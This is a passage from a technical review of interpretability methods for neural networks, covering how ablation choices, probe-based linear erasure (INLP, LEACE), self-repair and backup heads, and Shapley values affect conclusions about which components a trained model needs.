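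Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a component that normally carries exact information may have no neutral value. They also accept that a constant tuned to the task could activate paths the network had not been using, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant duplicates would waste capacity. Researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2 small on this same task, which makes that argument less convincing.

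### How circuit scores depend on the method

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose to explain how a trained network does a task. To score a circuit, they often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the original performance remains. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but it relies on the same replacements as a collapse test.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. They then rescored a published circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, measuring what percentage of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one remained after ablation. The original study had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at selected word positions.

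Other reasonable choices moved the score above 100% or below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at selected ones. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, with a median well above 100% at the selected positions. Yet Miller and colleagues consider that version the best match to the hypothesis, because the original researchers had specified their circuit as a set of connections. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

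Miller and colleagues found a cleaner case in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries information that the program uses only to work out positions, which are the same for every input. The connection appears necessary under zeroing, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them intact. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes when graded against the connections needed under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

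They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and want to know how the network picks the right name. This applies the distinction between presence and variation to a whole circuit.

### What later studies have done

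Some researchers have since used optimal ablation, but it has not become standard. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains one replacement vector for each component and uses them to search for circuits. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation, partly because the versions of mean ablation it tested barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence of necessity "under complete removal", and leaves optimal ablation to future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zero ablation for its main results, but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation.

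Such checks can overturn a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the group of inputs from which researchers extracted them than on other groups. They did under resample ablation, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation and reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activity and not from real specialisation. Whether researchers ablated whole components or individual connections mattered even more. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole source components left accuracy between 35% and 90%, while zeroing individual connections left it at 0.5% or less.

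In other cases the methods agree. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activity between prompts all identified the first MLP block of GPT-2 small as the most important group for recalling facts.

A better experimental design can also make the choice of replacement less important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well researchers can find backup heads by ranking heads on the damage from ablating each one. The score was the chance that a true backup ranked above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Rankings from ablating heads one at a time in the intact network scored between 0.603 with zeros as the replacement and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounted for the damage to the main heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacements tested. Agreement across replacements is therefore useful evidence, but only about what the experiment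 could test.

### Freezing weights while a network learns

All of these methods intervene on a network that has finished training. Holding weights fixed during training instead tests whether those weights need to change for the network to acquire a capability. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a network could need a representation early in training and stop using it later, or come to depend on a representation even though it could have learned the task without it.

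Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with 405,000 parameters on eight tasks at once. In some runs he froze the weights of one layer for the first 1,000 training steps. He counted a task as acquired once accuracy was at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row. The table gives the step at which the model acquired the hardest version of each of four tasks.

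| Task | No freezing | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 |
| Multiplication | never | 84,000 | never |

Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence for his hypothesis about how changes spread through the layers. The results for addition seem to show that early changes in the output layer help and early changes in the input layer hinder it, but when he repeated the experiment with a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed addition. Ordinary variation may explain the numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, an unfrozen network of the same size learned the same addition task at step 7,500, which is 12,000 steps earlier than the unfrozen network in this comparison.

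Even if a delay replicated, it would only show that early changes to a layer speed up learning. To show that the network must change the layer to acquire a capability, a researcher would have to freeze the layer throughout training and find that the network never learns the task.

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* compares freezing with damage. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, turn on the spot and hop in repeated cycles. Its network developed a group of neurons that stayed relatively stable across the three behaviours, which the researchers call the "self". As the robot moved on to a new behaviour, they froze the incoming weights of either this group or an equal number of other neurons. Across 594 matched pairs of runs, the robot did better with the stable group frozen than with the other neurons frozen, by a median of 1.6% over the evaluation window.

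In separate runs, the researchers lesioned the neurons by resetting them to new starting values of similar overall scale, then let training continue. Lesioning the stable group did more harm, by a median of 0.6% across 504 pairs. The freezing and lesioning effects are both small. When the researchers resampled the pairs, the predicted direction held 92.7% of the time for freezing and 91.3% for lesioning, although a rank-based comparison gave more than 99% for both.

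The two results suggest that what the stable group had learned helped the network learn the next behaviour. They don't show that a trained robot needs the group to walk, because in both experiments the network kept learning while the researchers measured its performance.

### Removing a component and training again

The robot lesion was also followed by retraining. During retraining, a network can rebuild what it lost or learn another method, so a small drop in performance afterwards doesn't show that the network wasn't using the component before it was removed.

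*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) measures how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. It studies networks that label each position in a sequence, and removes blocks that let a position use more distant context. On real genetic sequences, ablating the blocks in a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.2919 (±0.0701). Training a network without them lowered accuracy by only 0.0181 (±0.0105), about one sixteenth as much.

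The paper attributes the gap to the normalisation layers, which rescale activity using statistics such as averages. Statistics computed over the whole sequence carry information about distant positions. A network trained without the blocks learns to get its context from these statistics, while one trained with the blocks relies on the blocks instead. To check this explanation, the researchers varied only the normalisation layer, keeping the task, architecture, data and random seeds the same. They found that the size of the gap depended on which parts of the data the statistics covered.

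The paper treats the ablation figure as an overestimate of what the blocks contribute, since most of the context was available without them. That is right if the question is what this type of network needs for the task. The larger loss from ablation is the relevant figure for a question about one trained network, though part of that loss may come from spoofing. An engineer who ablates a component to remove a dangerous capability needs both figures if others will be able to train the model further.

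Training with dropout, which zeroes random components throughout training, can also prepare a network for ablation. Later parts of the network learn to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation measures the effect of deleting a component more accurately. But Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand. Dropout also rewards the network for spreading the same computation over many components, so losing any one of them matters less.

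## Whether the intervention removed the information

The replacements described so far act on a whole component. Researchers who start from a probe usually make a smaller cut. They remove only the direction that the probe uses and leave the rest of the layer live. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the residual stream after some layer, the ablated stream is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The network then continues from h′. Unless the variable is gone from h′, the network's score is not evidence of whether it needs the variable. The formula guarantees only that the original probe can no longer read the variable from h′.

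### The refit check

Jiang proposes testing the ablation by training a new probe on the ablated activations with the same procedure as before. If the new probe predicts the variable as well as the old one did, the ablation has not removed it.

Jiang's smallest example is a layer that stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Zeroing that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives the same output for every input, but a new probe reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy falls to chance if its later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second.

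Jiang concludes that neither result bears on necessity. That is right about the variable y but too strong about the direction. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, this trained network can't do the task without it, so the coordinate is necessary in the sense used here. But losing y can't explain the collapse, because y was still in the layer. A result where the capability survives can also mislead, because the network may have been using the other copy from the start.

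### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

If removing one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), originally to strip information such as gender from word vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations.
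2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a binary variable, this removes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The refit check is therefore built into every round. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the procedure as a collapse test. They erased a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, and measured how well the model could still predict words. As one matched control, they removed the same number of random directions. The results below come from BERT's last layer. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so the intact model scores about 94%.

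| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase (2 classes) | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for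 grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

### Jiang's experiments

Jiang applied both the single-direction test and INLP to networks trained on three tasks called parity, S3 and Dyck-2. In S3, the network gives the running result of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In Dyck-2, it reads a string of two kinds of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five types of network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates an internal state as it reads), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. All had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang used four random seeds for each combination of task and network type, for a total of 60 trained networks.

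After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them changed substantially. The effect on the task varied much more. On Dyck-2, removing the direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe read the depth as accurately as before. On parity and S3, the paper's main text gives drops between 0 and 4.9%. An appendix gives average drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Both sets are weak evidence about the variable, because a new probe could still read parity after the removal.

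Jiang then ran INLP on each network at the first layer where the variable became readable, removing at most 100 directions. The table shows averages over four seeds for parity and S3. A relative drop is one minus the retained fraction.

| Task (chance) | Network | Directions removed | Some runs hit the cap | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
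| Parity (50%) | Transformer | 96 | yes | 65.6% | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| | Mamba | 72 | no | 51.2% | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | no | 51.7% | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| | LSTM | 100 | yes | 85.9% | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | yes | 64.6% | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S3 (16.7%) | Transformer | 96 | yes | 19.4% | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| | Mamba | 97 | yes | 22.2% | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | no | 18.4% | 0.981 | 0.021 |
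| | LSTM | 100 | yes | 56.1% | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | yes | 34.9% | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows, erasure destroyed between 0.78 and 0.98 of the capability, while erasing random subspaces of the same size destroyed at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the task depends mostly on these representations and that the near-zero drops from removing single directions were due to the method.

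The separation was weaker on Dyck-2. Every run hit the cap there, and removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer was enough to cause drops between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compares the networks after 32 directions are removed. Erasure then caused a drop of 0.83 in the transformer, against 0.04 for random directions, and drops of 0.56 and 0.67 in the two Mamba versions, against 0.03 and 0.01. The LSTM dropped by 0.57, but removing random directions alone caused a drop of 0.28.

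Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. This reduced performance on parity by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, while removing random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. Removing only the probe's direction from the same Mamba model had reduced performance by 0.02%. That direction carried no more of the layer's variance than a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations.

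### The network that still solved the task

One of the four small Mamba networks trained on parity behaved differently from every other network in the study. Erasure finished after 23 directions, when a new probe for parity in the layer scored 51.4%, but the network's accuracy did not fall at all. On its face, this clearly shows that a network can keep a capability without the representation.

That reading is doubtful because the ablated layer was the last of four. Jiang notes that in the pretrained Mamba model, the last block's output goes only through a normalisation step, which rescales the vector, and then a linear output step. If the small network has the same layout, it computes each answer from the ablated vector alone. The right answer is the parity, so a network that still answers correctly must be getting parity from that vector. The erasure would then have hidden parity from the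 probe without removing it.

Normalisation could produce this result. Suppose the ablated vector is (1, b), where b is 3 or −3 equally often when y = 0, and 1 or −1 equally often when y = 1. Both classes have the same average, (1, 0), so logistic regression can do no better than chance. But rescaling each vector to length 1 makes the first coordinate about 0.32 when y = 0 and 0.71 when y = 1, so a linear output step can separate the classes. A nonlinear probe on the ablated activations would test this explanation, but Jiang doesn't report one. Alternatively, the ablation may have left a signal too faint for the probe to detect but strong enough for the output step to use.

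Jiang is cautious about the Mamba case for a different reason. Results varied so much between seeds, including in the pretrained models, that four runs aren't enough to tell whether Mamba is unusual.

### What the large drops show

By Jiang's own standard, a drop in performance can't show whether a network needs a variable if a new probe can still read that variable. Twelve of the 15 combinations of task and network include runs that hit the cap before the probe fell to chance. The most striking is the LSTM on parity, which lost 0.965 of its performance even though a new probe still read parity with 85.9% accuracy. A new linear readout at the same place would have done far better than the network's own output step. The network therefore failed because its output step relied on directions that the erasure had removed, as in the example of h = (y, y), and not because parity was missing.

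This still shows that the trained LSTM needs something in those 100 directions that it doesn't need in 100 random ones, but not what would happen if parity were unreadable. The erasure was complete in every run for only three combinations. One was the Mamba network that kept its accuracy, and the other two, both Mamba-2, lost 0.97 and 0.98.

Even those two results are less informative than they look. For parity and S3, the variable is the answer, and Jiang erased it at the last layer in every type of network except the GRU, where the layer varied between runs. As with patching the last token's final vector, removing every linear trace of the answer just before a linear output step will nearly always destroy performance, however the network computed the answer. Dyck-2 would be a better test because the erased layers come earlier and more computation follows them. But even after 100 directions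 were erased there, a new probe still scored between 31% and 45%, where chance is 9%.

### Exact linear erasure

Each round of INLP can also remove information about other things, so running more rounds would make this problem worse. *LEACE* (2023) avoids most of this by computing the erasure in one step. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier trained with a standard type of loss can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, so making the averages equal is enough. In the example of h = (y, y), the class averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Removing the first coordinate leaves averages of (0, 0) and (0, 1), which still differ, while removing the diagonal direction, along which the original averages differ, leaves (0, 0) for every input.

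Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W "whitens" the data by rescaling and decorrelating the directions so that all vary equally. P keeps only the part that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the variable's linear trace. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a binary variable, this means removing at most one direction in whitened coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out a single "steering" direction, a common practice, is the same operation only when the activations are already centred and whitened.

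This qualifies Jiang's finding that removing one direction isn't enough, because for parity one direction would be enough if it were suitably chosen rather than taken from a trained probe. The number of directions INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how redundantly a network stores a variable, although Jiang interprets the larger numbers in wider models that way. Earlier, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that one projection based on class averages hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

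Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study to see how much the choice of method matters. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Property erased | Majority-class guess | New probe after INLP | New probe after LEACE | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after LEACE |
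|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 10.8% | 16.3% | 14.6% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 33.9% | 25.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |

Most of the collapse in accuracy under INLP was a side effect of the method. For the first two properties, removing the same number of random directions did even more damage than INLP. LEACE lowered accuracy in all three cases, and by more than removing random directions did. BERT therefore does use these properties, but far less than the INLP figures suggest.

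The last row is also relevant to Jiang's pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. Jiang describes the drops in those models as a lower bound on the effect of complete erasure. That may be true of further rounds of INLP, but not necessarily of other methods. In BERT, LEACE left the 12 parts of speech less readable than INLP did, and lowered word accuracy by 4 points instead of 21.

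The choice of erasure method can change where a network appears to use a variable. *LEACE* used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to erase part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, whereas LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11.

### Information that comes back

Later layers can recover a variable that was erased at an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, the accuracy of probes for it on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently made it linearly readable again from what the erasure left behind.

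*LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the variable at every layer. The erasures have to be fitted in order, from the first layer to the last, because each one changes the activations that reach the next. Scrubbing part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while scrubbing random subspaces left it at 0.69. SAL, an older linear method, raised the loss to 3.24. Part of SAL's damage thus comes from how it erases the information, and the same may be true of LEACE. In the two largest Pythia models tested, LEACE pushed the loss above 3.1, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common they are. A model that had lost only part of speech could still have matched that baseline.

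### How strong the new probe should be

Linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear model can recover. After 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. To see why, suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the layer unchanged, yet an MLP block could compute y exactly.

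Jiang compared linear probes with a small nonlinear network on intact activations and found that they differed by at most 0.75 points at the layers where the variable was readable. This comparison can't show whether a nonlinear copy of the variable survived the erasure, because it used activations from before the erasure, on which the linear probes already scored above 99%.

There are stronger erasers, such as the one in *Shielded Representations* (2023), which uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe to decide what to remove. But none offers a general guarantee that the information is gone. *LEACE* reports that erasers built to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers fail against others, and conjectures that removing the information completely without badly damaging the activations is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

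A probe can also be too strong for this purpose. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that explaining a trained model depends on whether it already uses a property, not whether it could be trained to. They use separate probes, trained on intact activations, to score each intervention on completeness (how thoroughly it changes the target property) and selectivity (how well it preserves other properties). In BERT, every method they tested showed a tradeoff between the two, and methods that remove a property were much less reliable than methods that switch it to a different value.

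Their check is narrower than refitting the probe. If h = (y, y), a probe trained on intact activations might use only the first coordinate, so ablating that coordinate would look like complete erasure. A refitted probe would find the second copy, even if the network doesn't use it. When a network keeps the capability after an ablation, the refitted probe is the safer choice, and it should be able to compute at least what the remaining layers can. At the last layer, that means applying the network's own normalisation before a linear probe.

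The result of the check also depends on the data used. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a variable can be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable within part of it. For example, gender might be unreadable across all professions together but still readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same distinction for LEACE, which equalises averages overall but not within each group. A parity network might pass the check on a mixture of string lengths even though parity was still readable at each length.

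## When a capability survives although the representation was in use

A capability that survives an ablation may still have depended on the ablated component until then, even if the ablation removed all the information it was meant to remove. In the indirect object task, with its sentences about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, GPT-2 small uses three attention heads, called name movers, to copy the right name to the output. Researchers score the task by the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a margin of 2.57 in the intact network, of which the three heads directly contribute 2.52, but zeroing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28.

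A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, leaving aside its influence on later components. If later parts of the network make up for its loss within the same run, ablating it lowers the logit by less than this amount. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

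where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Four arrangements that hide a component's role

In standing redundancy, two routes carry the answer at all times, as in the OR circuit. A dormant backup, as in preemption, affects the answer only after another route has failed. Until then, it may produce no output, or it may be active but have no influence on later parts of the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives an example of a backup that is always active. The answer's logit depends on q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the main route works and 0 when that route is ablated. The backup b is always 1. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so ablating b or measuring the output's sensitivity to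 it gives the same result as for an irrelevant component.

The other two arrangements don't involve a second route. In Rushing and Nanda's example of released suppression, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, so the logit rises by only 0.3x. Zeroing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. In rescaling, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the step amplifies whatever remains.

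The table shows the results that four tests would give. In the first two rows, the right answer is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | Ablate the main component alone | Ablate both components | Copy the second component's clean activity into a corrupted run | Ablate the main component and freeze the second at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing redundancy | No loss | Collapse | Restores the answer | No loss |
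| Dormant backup that is silent until needed | No loss | Collapse | No effect | Collapse |
| Released suppression | Loss of 0.3x | Loss of 0.3x | Lowers the logit by 0.7x | Loss of x |
| Rescaling | Loss smaller than the direct effect | No second component to ablate | Patching the main component shows its contribution, altered by any change of scale | Loss equal to the direct effect, if the scale is frozen |

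Joint ablation shows that a second route exists, but not whether it was already working. Researchers can find out by freezing that route at the output it had in the intact model. A redundant route still carries the answer when frozen, while a silent backup can't start working.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Let S be the scaling factor of the final normalisation step in the intact network and S′ the factor after an ablation. If nothing else downstream changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

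Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, one head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating that head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term, from the change in scale, is 0.30 and the second, from removing the head, is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

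This kind of self-repair can't restore accuracy. The final normalisation step multiplies every logit by the same factor (ignoring any fixed bias), so it doesn't change their order. In the example, the ablation lowers the right answer's logit to 14.5. If a wrong answer's logit stays at 14.8, rescaling turns the two into 14.79 and 15.10. The right answer's logit has barely changed overall, but the network now gives the wrong answer. A researcher who measures only the right answer's logit could report that a capability survived when it didn't. Normalisation steps earlier in the network can affect accuracy, because they change what later layers receive.

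In one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair. They treat it as a rough indication. They suggest either freezing the normalisation factors during ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

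### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Rushing and Nanda trace the discovery of self-repair to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), who identified backup name movers in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating an attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect.

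They also measured MLP blocks that normally suppress the most likely answer, and these blocks suppressed it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP blocks suppressing less, so the study's strongest statistical evidence for self-repair mostly shows reduced suppression rather than one attention layer replacing another.

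Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Their measure covers only direct effects, so it could miss the repair of intermediate results that the network uses elsewhere.

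*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how the compensation in GPT-2 small is divided between heads, measured by their contributions to the margin between the right and wrong names.

| Heads | Intact network | After zeroing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The paper attributes the small loss to the eight backups, but by its own figures, the other heads compensated for slightly more. Before the ablation, the combined effect of those other heads was to suppress the right answer, so part of the change probably came from their suppressing it less. The backups were also already somewhat active in the intact network, where they contributed 0.57. As the experimenters reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the backups' output grew at each step, reaching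 15% above its normal size.

### How conditional co-ablation finds backups

Conditional co-ablation starts with a primary set, here the three name movers, and compares two measurements for every other head:

1. Ablate the head in the intact network and measure how much the output distribution changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and take the resulting output as a new reference.
3. Ablate the head as well and measure the further change from that reference.
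4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

The subtraction matters because a head that was important all along can also have a large effect in the damaged network. Without the subtraction, a true backup ranked above another head 75.8% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the full method. The full method's figure fell to about 40% when the primary set was instead one of 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in average depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. The method therefore doesn't simply find heads that respond to any damage of that size. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the full method's figure to 98.3%, so rescaling isn't the source of the result.

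A researcher running a collapse test can use the component under test as the primary set. She doesn't need to know the whole main route, since starting from one name mover also gave 94%. But the ranking is less precise near the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

The loss from freezing eight heads at their intact outputs shows whether they repair the damage. For a set X, it is

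loss(X) = margin(name movers ablated) − margin(name movers ablated, X frozen)

Besides the selected and random heads already mentioned, the experimenters froze sets chosen in other ways.

| How the eight frozen heads were chosen | Loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
| Activity most correlated with the name movers' | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |
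| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of importance in the intact network | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Effect in the damaged network, without subtraction | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Random | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 on average |

Freezing the AtP* set did more than twice as much harm as freezing the documented backups, even though the set contains none of them. Freezing blocks every change the heads would have made after the damage, including any easing of suppression. A frozen head that normally suppresses the right name keeps doing so at full strength, even though the name movers it opposed are gone. Results from another selection method, based on changes in heads' direct contributions, support this explanation. Freezing the heads it selected caused a loss of 1.62, and its selections repeatedly included a head known to work against the name movers.

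The paper therefore treats the loss as evidence that a set of heads matters after the damage, but says a larger loss does not mean a closer match to the backup route. This applies to its own method too, so a loss of 0.90 is not better than 0.57. To test the match, the experimenters ablated each set together with the name movers and compared the result with that of ablating the documented backups. The average difference in margin was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random sets, 1.79 for the correlation method and 2.70 for AtP*. Conditional co-ablation came closest, but beat chance only modestly on this measure. It did better on the full output distribution, where its divergence from the documented result was 0.17, against 0.47 for random sets.

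Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In four groups of experiments on GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and the loss from freezing it averaged 0.12. In eight other models, ablating a primary set of heads along with heads chosen by the method did more damage than ablating the primary set along with random heads. But nobody has documented which heads are backups in those models, so the test can't show whether the method found them.

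### The cost of testing combinations

Ablating the name movers and their documented backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects (0.67). A margin of 1.27 remained, about half of the original, so other heads can also support the task.

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven, far too many to try. Conditional co-ablation tests its 141 candidates against one primary set, so it needs only 283 evaluations plus the clean run. It measures the combined effect of a candidate's interactions with that set without measuring each one separately.

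Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to account for combinations. Let v(C) be the network's performance when only the components in C are intact. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which one could add components to the network:

φᵢ = average over orderings of [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C contains the components that come before i. In the OR circuit, accuracy is 50% with neither A nor B and 100% with either or both. Each component adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 25 points, although ablating either one alone has no effect.

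A circuit with a silent backup has the same Shapley values, because its accuracy is the same under each combination of ablations. Shapley values can therefore reveal redundancy, but they can't show which route the intact network was using.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, versus 148 for random play. Nineteen neurons form 524,288 combinations, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orderings.

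Removing neuron 0 alone did almost no harm, although the neuron had the highest Shapley value of any. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, even though removing the neuron also removes that connection. This is because neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Another neuron excites it, and its connection to itself normally inhibits it. Without that connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player does nothing. Removing the whole neuron, or also cutting the input that excites it, prevents this.

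The example shows that a joint ablation can do less damage than one of its parts alone. It also shows the limits of a Shapley ranking, since neuron 0 ranks first on an average over many damaged networks, but the intact network plays just as well without it. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that Shapley values show how much an element contributes, not what it computes, and they had to examine the connections to find the explanation.

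### Whether networks keep spare copies

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair surprising because protection against damage that never happens in normal use seems to waste parameters. The same reasoning suggests that training should remove spare copies. Ye and Cui (2026) tested this in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* by giving a language model a new place to store information.

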